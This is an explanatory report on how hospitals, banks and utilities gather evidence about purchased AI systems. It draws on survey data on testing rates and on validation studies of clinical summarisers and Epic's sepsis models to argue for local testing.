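# Third-party assurance of AI systems deployed by non-specialist organisations

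## What AI assurance is and who takes part

Hospitals, banks, utilities and many other organisations now use AI systems in their work that they bought and could not have built. AI assurance means gathering evidence about such a system and the process behind it, and reporting how far that evidence justifies trust. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the vendor is the company that sells or supplies it.

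Take a hospital with 60 beds whose doctors lose hours to reading old notes. A vendor offers a tool that reads a patient's record and writes a short summary. The hospital has a small IT department and nobody on the staff who has ever tested a language model. Before it signs, it has to find out:

- Which notes does the tool read, and what happens when a record is too long for it?
- How did the vendor test it, on whose patients, and did anyone outside the company check the results?
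- On this hospital's own notes, how often does a summary leave out something a doctor needed, or state something the record does not contain?
- Does it work less well for some groups of patients?
- Who answers for the harm if a doctor acts on a bad summary?

Once doctors are using the tool, other questions take over:

- Are the summaries still as good as they were in the trial?
- Has the vendor changed the model or its instructions, and did anyone tell the hospital?
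- Where does a nurse report a bad summary, and who acts on the report?
- What would make the hospital switch the tool off?

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends asking the vendor how it tested the tool for the intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the place of use. The two bodies point out that hospitals often get their tools from outside, and that those tools may never have had consistent external review.

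UC San Diego Health, a much bigger buyer, has published its own test of a summary tool that Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records, builds into its software. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten physicians used the tool on recent patient records in a test environment in August and September 2024 and left written comments on 147 summaries. The physicians found the tool acceptable overall. Seventy-one comments were favourable, 46 concerned missing information and 5 concerned false information. These figures count comments from ten people in one health system, so they are not error rates. One summary left out that the patient was under assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it drew on recorded this. Another described a "severe" narrowing of a heart valve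 as "moderate".

That tool used the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already old at the time of the trial and is far behind the models vendors can buy now. Newer models still omit important information, though. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then showed two clinicians ten possible omissions for each summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed as clinically meaningful by at least one clinician.

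### Assurance, audit and related terms

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), divides AI assurance into measuring how a system performs, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the findings. The goal is what DSIT calls justified trust, which is trust based on reliable evidence. Without that evidence, doctors at the small hospital could rely on the summaries because they read well, or they could ignore a tool that works and waste the money the hospital spent on it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, defines assurance similarly and treats audits, certification and evaluations as tools within it.

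ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines those tools fairly exactly. Testing determines a characteristic of something by a set procedure. For example, the hospital runs the AI tool on the records of 100 former patients and counts the missing diagnoses. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and judges objectively how far something meets requirements fixed beforehand, such as the vendor's own written rule for announcing changes to the model. Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets a standard. When the vendor makes that statement about its own product, the correct term is "declaration", though the two can look much alike in a brochure. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. According to a note in the vocabulary, a statement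 of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

The distinction between assurance and audit is the least settled part of this vocabulary. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), who built an assurance framework at Carnegie Mellon University, contrast the two in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their account, assurance examines both a system's outcomes and the process that led to them, while an audit examines only the outcomes. Assurance runs throughout the system's life, whereas audits mostly come after deployment. Audits are also more punitive, establishing what is wrong and which rules the system breaks, while assurance is more constructive and has the assessor work with the people involved to reduce the risks. An audit of the hospital's summariser might count omissions a year after purchase, whereas assurance would also have examined, before purchase,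 how the vendor decided which notes the tool should read.

Many authors use the words differently. Kim and colleagues themselves cite Birhane and colleagues, whose "ecosystem audits" cover design and deployment processes, and Raji and colleagues, whose audits span the whole lifecycle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "audit" for a continuing activity that covers a company's governance and safety culture. ISO/IEC also go beyond outcomes, listing management systems and processes among the things one can audit. The contrast between punitive and constructive seems the weakest of the three, because the tone of an audit depends a good deal on who ordered it and what happens afterwards. In all these uses, an audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it is one part of assurance. A hospital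 offered "an AI audit" should therefore ask what the assessor will examine, against which criteria, and whether anyone will check the system again after an update.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interest in the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, examines it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. The vendor's tests of its summariser therefore produce first-party evidence, and the hospital's tests produce second-party evidence.

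The labels depend on who controls the assessment. If the hospital hires a consultant and directs the work, the result is still second-party evidence. A consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control produces first-party evidence. ISO/IEC also count regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. Usage elsewhere is looser. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the assessors are external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company could perhaps qualify.

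How much an assessor's independence matters depends on who will read the findings. A hospital that only wants to know whether to buy an AI tool may be well served by a consultant who answers to it. If it also wants the findings to convince an insurer or another hospital, those readers have reason to prefer an assessor that neither the buyer nor the seller controls. Once the hospital tells patients or a regulator that its use of the tool is safe, it is making a claim itself, and its own tests become first-party evidence.

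### From the model's developer to the patient

Vendors usually do not build everything they sell. Many products rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as a large language model (LLM), that another company developed. The EU's AI Act distinguishes organisations further down the supply chain by role. In the text reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a deployer is a body "using an AI system under its authority", and a provider is one that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that built its own summariser and ran it under its own name would be both a provider and a deployer.

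In the San Diego trial, each link has a name. The columns on the right show what someone in each position typically knows and does not know.

| Link | In San Diego | Knows | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model developer | OpenAI | How it trained the model; results on general tests | The hospital's notes; what doctors do with a summary |
| Vendor | Epic | The instructions to the model; how the tool selects notes; users' ratings | The model's training data; which fact a given doctor needed |
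| Deployer | UC San Diego Health | Its own records, staff and working habits | How the developer trained the model; changes that nobody announces |
| Doctor | The ten physicians | The summary and, with time, the notes | What the summary leaves out, until they read the notes |
| Affected person | The patient with the narrowed valve | Their own history and symptoms | The summary; often, that a tool wrote one |

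An assessor who needs complete information about a system has to collect it from the parties in several of these rows. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what assessors may need: the system's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing the system, and documents on its management. The 60-bed hospital can supply its own notes, the summaries and its share of the monitoring. The vendor or developer holds most of the rest and may withhold it for commercial reasons, and assurance firms often struggle to get it.

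Information also gets lost between users and the vendor. Epic required users at UC San Diego Health to fill in a structured rating, and they rated 133 of 208 summaries positively. The health system had separately encouraged written comments, which included criticism of some of the positively rated summaries. A vendor that read only the ratings would have missed that criticism.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), on a system at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, places such summaries somewhere between raw clinical notes and documents for patients, and warns that a mistake can pass into later documentation and into what staff tell the patient. The last check is the doctor, who according to Kahl and colleagues has to verify the summary and would be liable for acting on a false one. Verification is demanding because, although someone who knows the patient may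 notice a false statement, the doctor has to read the notes to find an omission, which is the work the hospital bought the tool to avoid.

Some of the most ambitious plans for outside scrutiny cover only AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* expressly excludes companies that only deploy other firms' systems, because developers control a model's basic behaviour. This limit is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it means the plan does not cover deployers such as the 60-bed hospital.

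Organisations outside the chain also take part. DSIT names regulators, standards bodies that agree the criteria, accreditation bodies that vouch for assessors, professional bodies, researchers and civil society groups. Other firms sell assurance. The UK government put the British market at more than 524 companies in 2024, of which third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part.

### The model and the application

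A model is one component of what the hospital buys. The application is the whole system in use: the model, the data sources, the prompts (standing instructions to the model), the filters, the interface and the people. Recital 97 of the AI Act likewise distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems.

The San Diego tool used one fixed prompt for every site and specialty, and it could handle only 8,192 tokens, or fragments of text, counting input and output together. Twenty-seven comments concerned technical limits of this sort, and one doctor complained that the limit left room for only two notes. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the single prompt also caused some of the omissions, since emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a record. The hospital, as the buyer, could not have learned anything about the prompt from GPT-4's scores on medical exams.

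*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, makes this point more generally. A model's high rank on a public leaderboard does not show that a product built on it is fit for use, because the product may fail once a company adds its own data and filters and conversations get longer. The same weakness also takes different forms in different settings. Hallucination, the production of false statements, may appear as an invented historical fact in a general-purpose model and as an invented refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. So a new prompt or a new model, even a better one, gives the hospital a different application from the one it tested.

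### Predictive, generative and agentic systems

*Article 3* of the AI Act (European Commission) defines AI systems to include those that produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the tests for these outputs differ a great deal.

A predictive system estimates something that later turns out to be true or false. If the hospital had bought a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it could check which patients developed sepsis and count the tool's hits, misses and false alarms. These counts become less reliable once the tool is in use, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if staff act on it and prevent the illness.

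A generative system, such as the summariser, produces text, images or other content, and many different outputs would usually be acceptable. Checking a summary for hallucinations is laborious but straightforward, because each statement can be compared with the record. Omissions are harder to check because, as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no fixed set of claims to check, and somebody has to decide what in the record mattered. Clinicians can disagree even on simpler judgements. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to mark, for 300 sentences from patients' notes, whether a summary stated the content directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An LLM doing the same task agreed with them less, at 0.45 and 0.41.

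An agentic system acts on its own through other software. If the next version of the hospital's tool also ordered overdue heart scans and wrote to patients, a wrong word in a summary could become a wrong order. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to measure both the outcome and the path to it, including whether the agent did what it reported doing. If the agent has a fixed workflow, it is fair to check the exact sequence of steps. An agent that plans for itself may reach the right result by another route, so it makes more sense to check the end state, such as whether the right patient has the right order on file. The evaluator needs a copy of the agent's connections to other software for these checks, isolated from live records. The European Commission explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that an agent will typically count as an AI system.

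One product can combine several of these functions, so the hospital may need several kinds of test for a single purchase. Someone has to answer each question on the hospital's list. The hospital therefore has to work out which checks its own staff can run, which it should hand to an outside specialist, which depend on powers that only a regulator has, and which one hospital or a group of them could carry out once for all the others. A bank or a utility that buys an AI system has to settle the same four questions.

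## How much hospitals, banks and utilities test today

An organisation can run a check itself only if it has the means to carry out a test and make sense of the result. Those means are its evaluation capacity, which has four parts:

- Staff skill: someone who can design a test, run it and interpret what comes out.
- Usable local data: enough of the organisation's own cases, in a form that a tester can work with, and with the right answers known or obtainable.
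- Access to the system: a way to run the tool on those cases outside live work, and enough information about its workings to explain a failure.
- Money and time: a budget, and hours that staff can take from their other duties.

An organisation can have one of these without the others. The 60-bed hospital owns thousands of notes but employs nobody who has tested a language model. Banks often have skilled staff but little access. According to a 2025 Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance, a financial firm may see too little of a vendor's internal controls to assess the risk properly, and even less of what the vendor's subcontractors do.

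An organisation with plenty of records can still have too little data for a test, because the test needs enough cases of what the tool is meant to detect. Suppose a small hospital has 40 confirmed sepsis cases in a year and its warning tool catches 30 of them. The measured hit rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with that result) runs from 60% to 86%. With 400 cases and the same hit rate, the interval would run from 71% to 79%. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2026) lists small samples among the obstacles for rural hospitals, along with a lack of technical infrastructure, money and dedicated staff.

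Staff at European hospitals, interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, described AI purchases that depended on one motivated physician, who often lacked the time, technical expertise or knowledge of procedure to see them through. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 published frameworks for introducing AI in healthcare and concluded that many smaller organisations lack the resources to follow them. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health System, told fathomai in *The Missing Layer* that using external auditors for every application would be unworkable, though for high-risk decisions it becomes "almost a standard".

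### What American hospitals use

The most detailed figures come from the American Hospital Association (AHA), which surveys hospitals every year about their information technology. It writes to the chief executive and asks that whoever knows most about the hospital's IT fill in the form. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025 and weighted them to represent the country's non-federal acute care hospitals. Of these, 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. (The text of the paper also gives 66% for predictive AI, but its own cross-tabulation shows that this is the share of hospitals using both kinds.)

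The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation. Fewer hospitals used AI for the kind of summary the 60-bed hospital wants. A third used it to summarise patients' charts at nurse handovers, and 26% when a patient arrived from another place of care.

In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI integrated with the electronic health record, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). The share nearly doubled to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues call the 77% more than double the previous year's rate, which somewhat overstates the growth because the AHA asked only about integrated generative AI in 2024.

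Most hospitals that use AI buy at least some of it. Among surveyed hospitals with any AI in 2025, 88% had tools from a company other than the supplier of their health record system, and three quarters had tools from that supplier. About half reported tools of their own, but Richwine and colleagues suspect that these are mostly commercial models that the hospital has adapted, for example by writing its own prompts.

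A hospital that wants evidence about a predictive model must at least know who developed it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large rise in one year is doubtful, and a change in who responded could explain part of it, but one hospital in six is still a large share.

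### How many of them test

Richwine and colleagues cover adoption but not testing, so the latest national figures on testing appear to come from the AHA's 2024 survey. These figures cover only predictive models. The AHA asked hospitals what share of these models they had evaluated on their own or their health system's data for accuracy, for bias, and again after introducing them.

Among hospitals with predictive AI in their health records, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most. 74% had tested at least some for bias, and 57% all or most. 79% had evaluated at least some after introducing them, and 58% all or most. The share testing all or most of their models had risen since 2023, when it was 63% for accuracy and about 45% for bias.

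Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals reported no testing at all, but 15% answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for evaluation after introduction. Another department may have done the testing in these cases, since three quarters of hospitals made more than one body accountable for evaluating models and only 41% named the IT staff among them. But if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT cannot say whether anyone has tested its models, the results probably don't reach the people who run those models every day.

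The averages also don't show the large differences between hospitals. The table gives the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their predictive models in 2024.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | For accuracy | For bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
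| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Testing rates differ more between independent hospitals and members of a system than between large and small hospitals, and the gap is growing. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, the share that reported testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% for system members between 2023 and 2024, but fell from 44% to 41% for independents. Only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members, so the low testing rates apply to a fairly small group. These comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the hospitals. If the 60-bed hospital is independent, most hospitals like it that use predictive AI do not report testing all or most of their models.

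Everson and colleagues also counted how many hospitals combined the three kinds of check. Their group is slightly larger, at 1,752 hospitals, because it includes those whose models run outside the health record. Of these, 46.7% applied all three checks to most or all of their models, and 32.6% applied none of the three that widely. The 32.6% includes hospitals that tested only some of their models and, judging by the totals, those that answered "don't know".

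Everson and colleagues then asked whether the hospitals that test most are also the first to adopt generative AI. Among hospitals that already used it or planned to within a year, those with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with only one. Hospitals with no checks were also slower than those with one, so less testing did not consistently go with faster adoption. Hospitals that got predictive AI from the supplier of their health record were 22 points more likely to be early users. The researchers suggest that adoption may depend more on that supplier, and on money, than on a hospital's ability to evaluate what it adopts. Their data come from a single point in time and cannot prove this, but it is plausible. A tool that arrives inside software the hospital already runs needs no separate purchase, so there may be no obvious moment at which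 anyone would insist on a test.

The AHA's 2024 questions on testing did not cover generative AI. No national figure comparable to the 71% exists for ambient documentation and chart summaries, which spread quickly in 2025.

### What a hospital means by "tested"

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures are very little help in judging the quality of the tests. The AHA's form gave sensitivity (the share of real cases a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy) as examples of accuracy. It had no questions about how many patients the test covered, who decided the right answers, or what result would have led the hospital to reject the model. A hospital could tick "all models" whether it had looked at 50 records in one afternoon or followed 20,000 patients for a year.

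The AHA accepted tests on data from the "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could truthfully answer yes if its system's main hospital, in a city with quite different patients, had done the testing. Tests done elsewhere may therefore explain some of the advantage of system members in the table. Sharing the work this way may be sensible, but it provides weaker evidence about the small hospital's own patients.

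About half of the hospitals did not reply to the survey in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that these hospitals were more often small, rural and independent. To compensate, researchers give more weight to replies from similar hospitals, but this corrects only for traits they can measure. Hospitals that lacked the staff to answer the survey probably also lack the staff to test models, so the true rates of testing may well be lower.

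A smaller survey gives some idea of what organisations do when they say they test AI. In August 2026 the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, and the firm KLAS Research published the answers of about two dozen health system executives. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% evaluated purchased AI tools before use, but only 11 of 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing them. At least 12 of the organisations that test therefore do so without one. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor and required the business side to sign off the result. Others ran limited pilots, or had people do the same task as the AI and compared the results. Some executives said that testing was difficult when the AI sat inside a vendor's platform or when they could not try it on their own data.

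In *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, Pennic (2026) reports that 17 of the executives complained about relying on manual spreadsheets, 14 about teams that define the same data differently, and 11 about a lack of talent or resources. If two departments count readmissions differently, a hospital cannot properly check a tool that predicts them, even with good analysts.

This group is small and probably not typical. UPMC has built its own testing platform, Ahavi, so it has some stake in the finding that others lack one. But if executives at organisations like these describe such uneven methods, small independent hospitals are unlikely to be doing better.

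Record-keeping seems to be weak too. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days. Without such a trail, an outside assessor would struggle to establish what the hospital had tested and which version it had used.

### Banks

Banks start from a stronger position than hospitals because they have long practised model risk management (validating, challenging and monitoring the models they rely on), partly because their supervisors expect it. Some in the industry even complain of too much checking, which few hospitals could do. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) describes meetings that the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025, where cautious risk teams and traditional validation methods were cited as slowing the introduction of AI.

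The best recent numbers come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms four times, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024) and to 86% in 2026 (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026).

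Outside suppliers provide much of the AI that UK financial firms use. Third-party products made up a third of all uses in 2024, up from 17% two years earlier, and nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that matter most to the firms in 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2024 one, which counts all uses rather than only the most important systems.

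凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times's coverage, also reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' AI systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own assurances of safety. (The Chinese word for "safety" can also mean security, so the original question may have been narrower.) These firms may also test the systems themselves, but even in a sector with many professional validators, most depend mainly on first-party evidence for the AI they buy.

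Firms are more careful about how much they let AI do. According to 凤凰网, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Limiting what an agent may do reduces the harm from errors nobody tested for, but it does not show how often the agent errs.

These figures are again firms' own reports, and only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. The percentages also combine financial firms of different kinds and sizes, so they cannot show whether a small bank with two analysts is less able to test its AI systems than a large one with a validation department, though the hospital figures make that a reasonable guess.

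### Utilities

Neither the AHA's survey nor the Bank of England's covers electricity and water companies, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for them. Their capacity to test probably varies a good deal with the task. An electricity company that buys a tool to forecast demand learns the true demand the next day, so within months it has plenty of data to test against. If the same company buys a tool that predicts which transformers will fail, it may see only a handful of failures a year and have the same problem as the small hospital with sepsis. Finding out whether utilities have the staff, access and time to run either test would mean surveying them, and the AHA's questions on testing would need little rewording.

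## Why a result from elsewhere does not show that a system works here

Organisations that do not test an AI system themselves usually rely on results from elsewhere, such as the vendor's figures or a study at another hospital. These results describe how the system performed on particular cases, in a particular place and period. Local validity is the extent to which evidence shows that a system performs well enough for a stated use on the deployer's own cases and in its own workflow. A product can have local validity in one hospital but not in another. For example, researchers developed T-MACS, a clinical prediction model, at one Manchester hospital and validated it at others in the area. According to *Targeted validation*, those results match the model's intended use in Manchester but would be of limited value in London, where it would need a new test.

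The argument for testing locally runs as follows:

1. A system's performance depends on the cases it meets, on how staff record the data and on the workflow around it.
2. Cases, records and workflows differ between sites.
3. The differences are often large enough to change whether, or how, an organisation should use the system.
4. The vendor cannot observe them.
5. So someone has to measure performance at the site.

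Few people dispute that a system's performance depends on its setting and that settings differ, but it is less obvious that these differences often matter and that vendors cannot see them.

### What the performance measures mean

Suppose a warning tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80% of patients who have the condition and raises no alert for 90% of those who do not. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it also depends on how common the condition is.

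| Among 1,000 patients | If 10% have the condition | If 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms (10% of the others) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

If p is the share of patients with the condition, the positive predictive value is sensitivity × p, divided by the sum of sensitivity × p and (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). The tool is identical in both columns, but in the second hospital six alerts in seven are wrong. A bank would see the same effect if it bought a fraud detector that the vendor had tested on accounts with five times as much fraud as its own customers' accounts.

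Many tools give a risk rather than an alert. A tool is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10% have the condition. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy once the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, the doctor will order many unnecessary biopsies, even if the model ranks the patients correctly.

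The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Vendors like to quote it because it summarises performance across every possible alert threshold, but for the same reason, a hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts its staff will get. A badly calibrated model can also have a high AUROC.

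### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation. They applied the model to about 38,500 past hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and got an AUROC of 0.63.

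Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the model's results at the hospital's alert threshold. The model flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It missed 67% of sepsis cases. Of the roughly 840 it caught, 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have helped most.

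Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company also said each health system has to set its own thresholds, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This reply is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC. A health system also needs local data to choose a threshold sensibly.

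A better defence of Epic's figure is that part of the drop to 0.63 probably reflects how the two sides measured, rather than any difference between hospitals. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities and left out alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, cite the case as an example of what happens when a model is used on a new population, but on its own it is weaker evidence for that than they suggest.

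A later study of nine hospitals is more informative because it compared the same model across sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUROC for each hospital, ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

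Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four large health systems that had each done this training. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

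| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that score | Septic patients without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, and Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time, but that figure would have been little help in setting up the tool. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. Nor can a hospital predict its alert burden from its sepsis rate alone. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct than at Michigan, because its specificity was 96% against Michigan's 83%.

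These figures may somewhat overstate how well the system performs. Staff were already seeing the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases but staff do not see its output. They tested the revised model without local training at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% by the first method and about 4% by the second. So even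 within one hospital group, a buyer has to ask which method produced the reported figure.

### How much the differences between sites matter

The most obvious difference between sites is in their patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere.

Differences in how staff record and measure things are easy to overlook. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy varied between roughly 0% and 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. They also describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, symptoms and similar traits, and to 0.52 when they also matched the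 scanner and the urgency of the order. The model had apparently relied heavily on how the hospital handled its patients, which may be quite different elsewhere.

Measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version of Epic's revised sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied.

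Differences in workflow can reduce a system's accuracy just as much. Epic's revised model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a reliable score. That share would be smaller at a hospital with a faster laboratory. Many hospitals also mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

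These examples show that large differences occur, but people tend to write up failures, so it helps to look at wider reviews. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning studies in which most models did worse on outside data, though only just under a quarter of all the models lost more than 0.10. In the review by Patel and colleagues, Epic's index of patient deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the company's 0.80, whereas its end-of-life index reached 0.76 against a reported 0.89. Even for the deterioration index, results at seven hospitals in one study ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

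A result from elsewhere can also make a model look worse than it would be in its intended setting. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes hospitals where a conventional outside test suggested that a model transferred poorly. That conclusion changed once the researchers accounted for how closely the outside patients resembled the intended ones.

A tool that works in a large academic centre may give a small hospital many more false alerts for each correct one, even if it ranks patients equally well in both. At Mass General Brigham, a sepsis model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.88 in the academic hospitals and 0.89 in the two critical access hospitals (an American category of small rural hospitals). But sepsis was much rarer in the rural hospitals, and the share of alerts that were correct, averaged over all thresholds,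 was about 12% there, compared with 25% in the academic hospitals.

The evidence for other sectors is thinner. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods for making predictions from tables of data, which a bank might use to predict credit risk or a utility to predict demand. The methods' ranking on company data differed markedly from their ranking on public datasets.

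So the third premise holds in its modest form. Differences between sites are often large enough to matter, though perhaps not in most cases, and a buyer can rarely tell in advance whether they will matter in its own.

### What the vendor can see

The fourth premise is too strong. With permission, a vendor whose software holds a hospital's records could learn a lot about the hospital's patients and how its staff respond to alerts. Epic let hospitals adapt its revised model because it recognised that sites differ. In a 2026 statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic pointed out that most of the studies in the review concerned its older models, and that advice to validate locally was consistent with its own guidance to customers.

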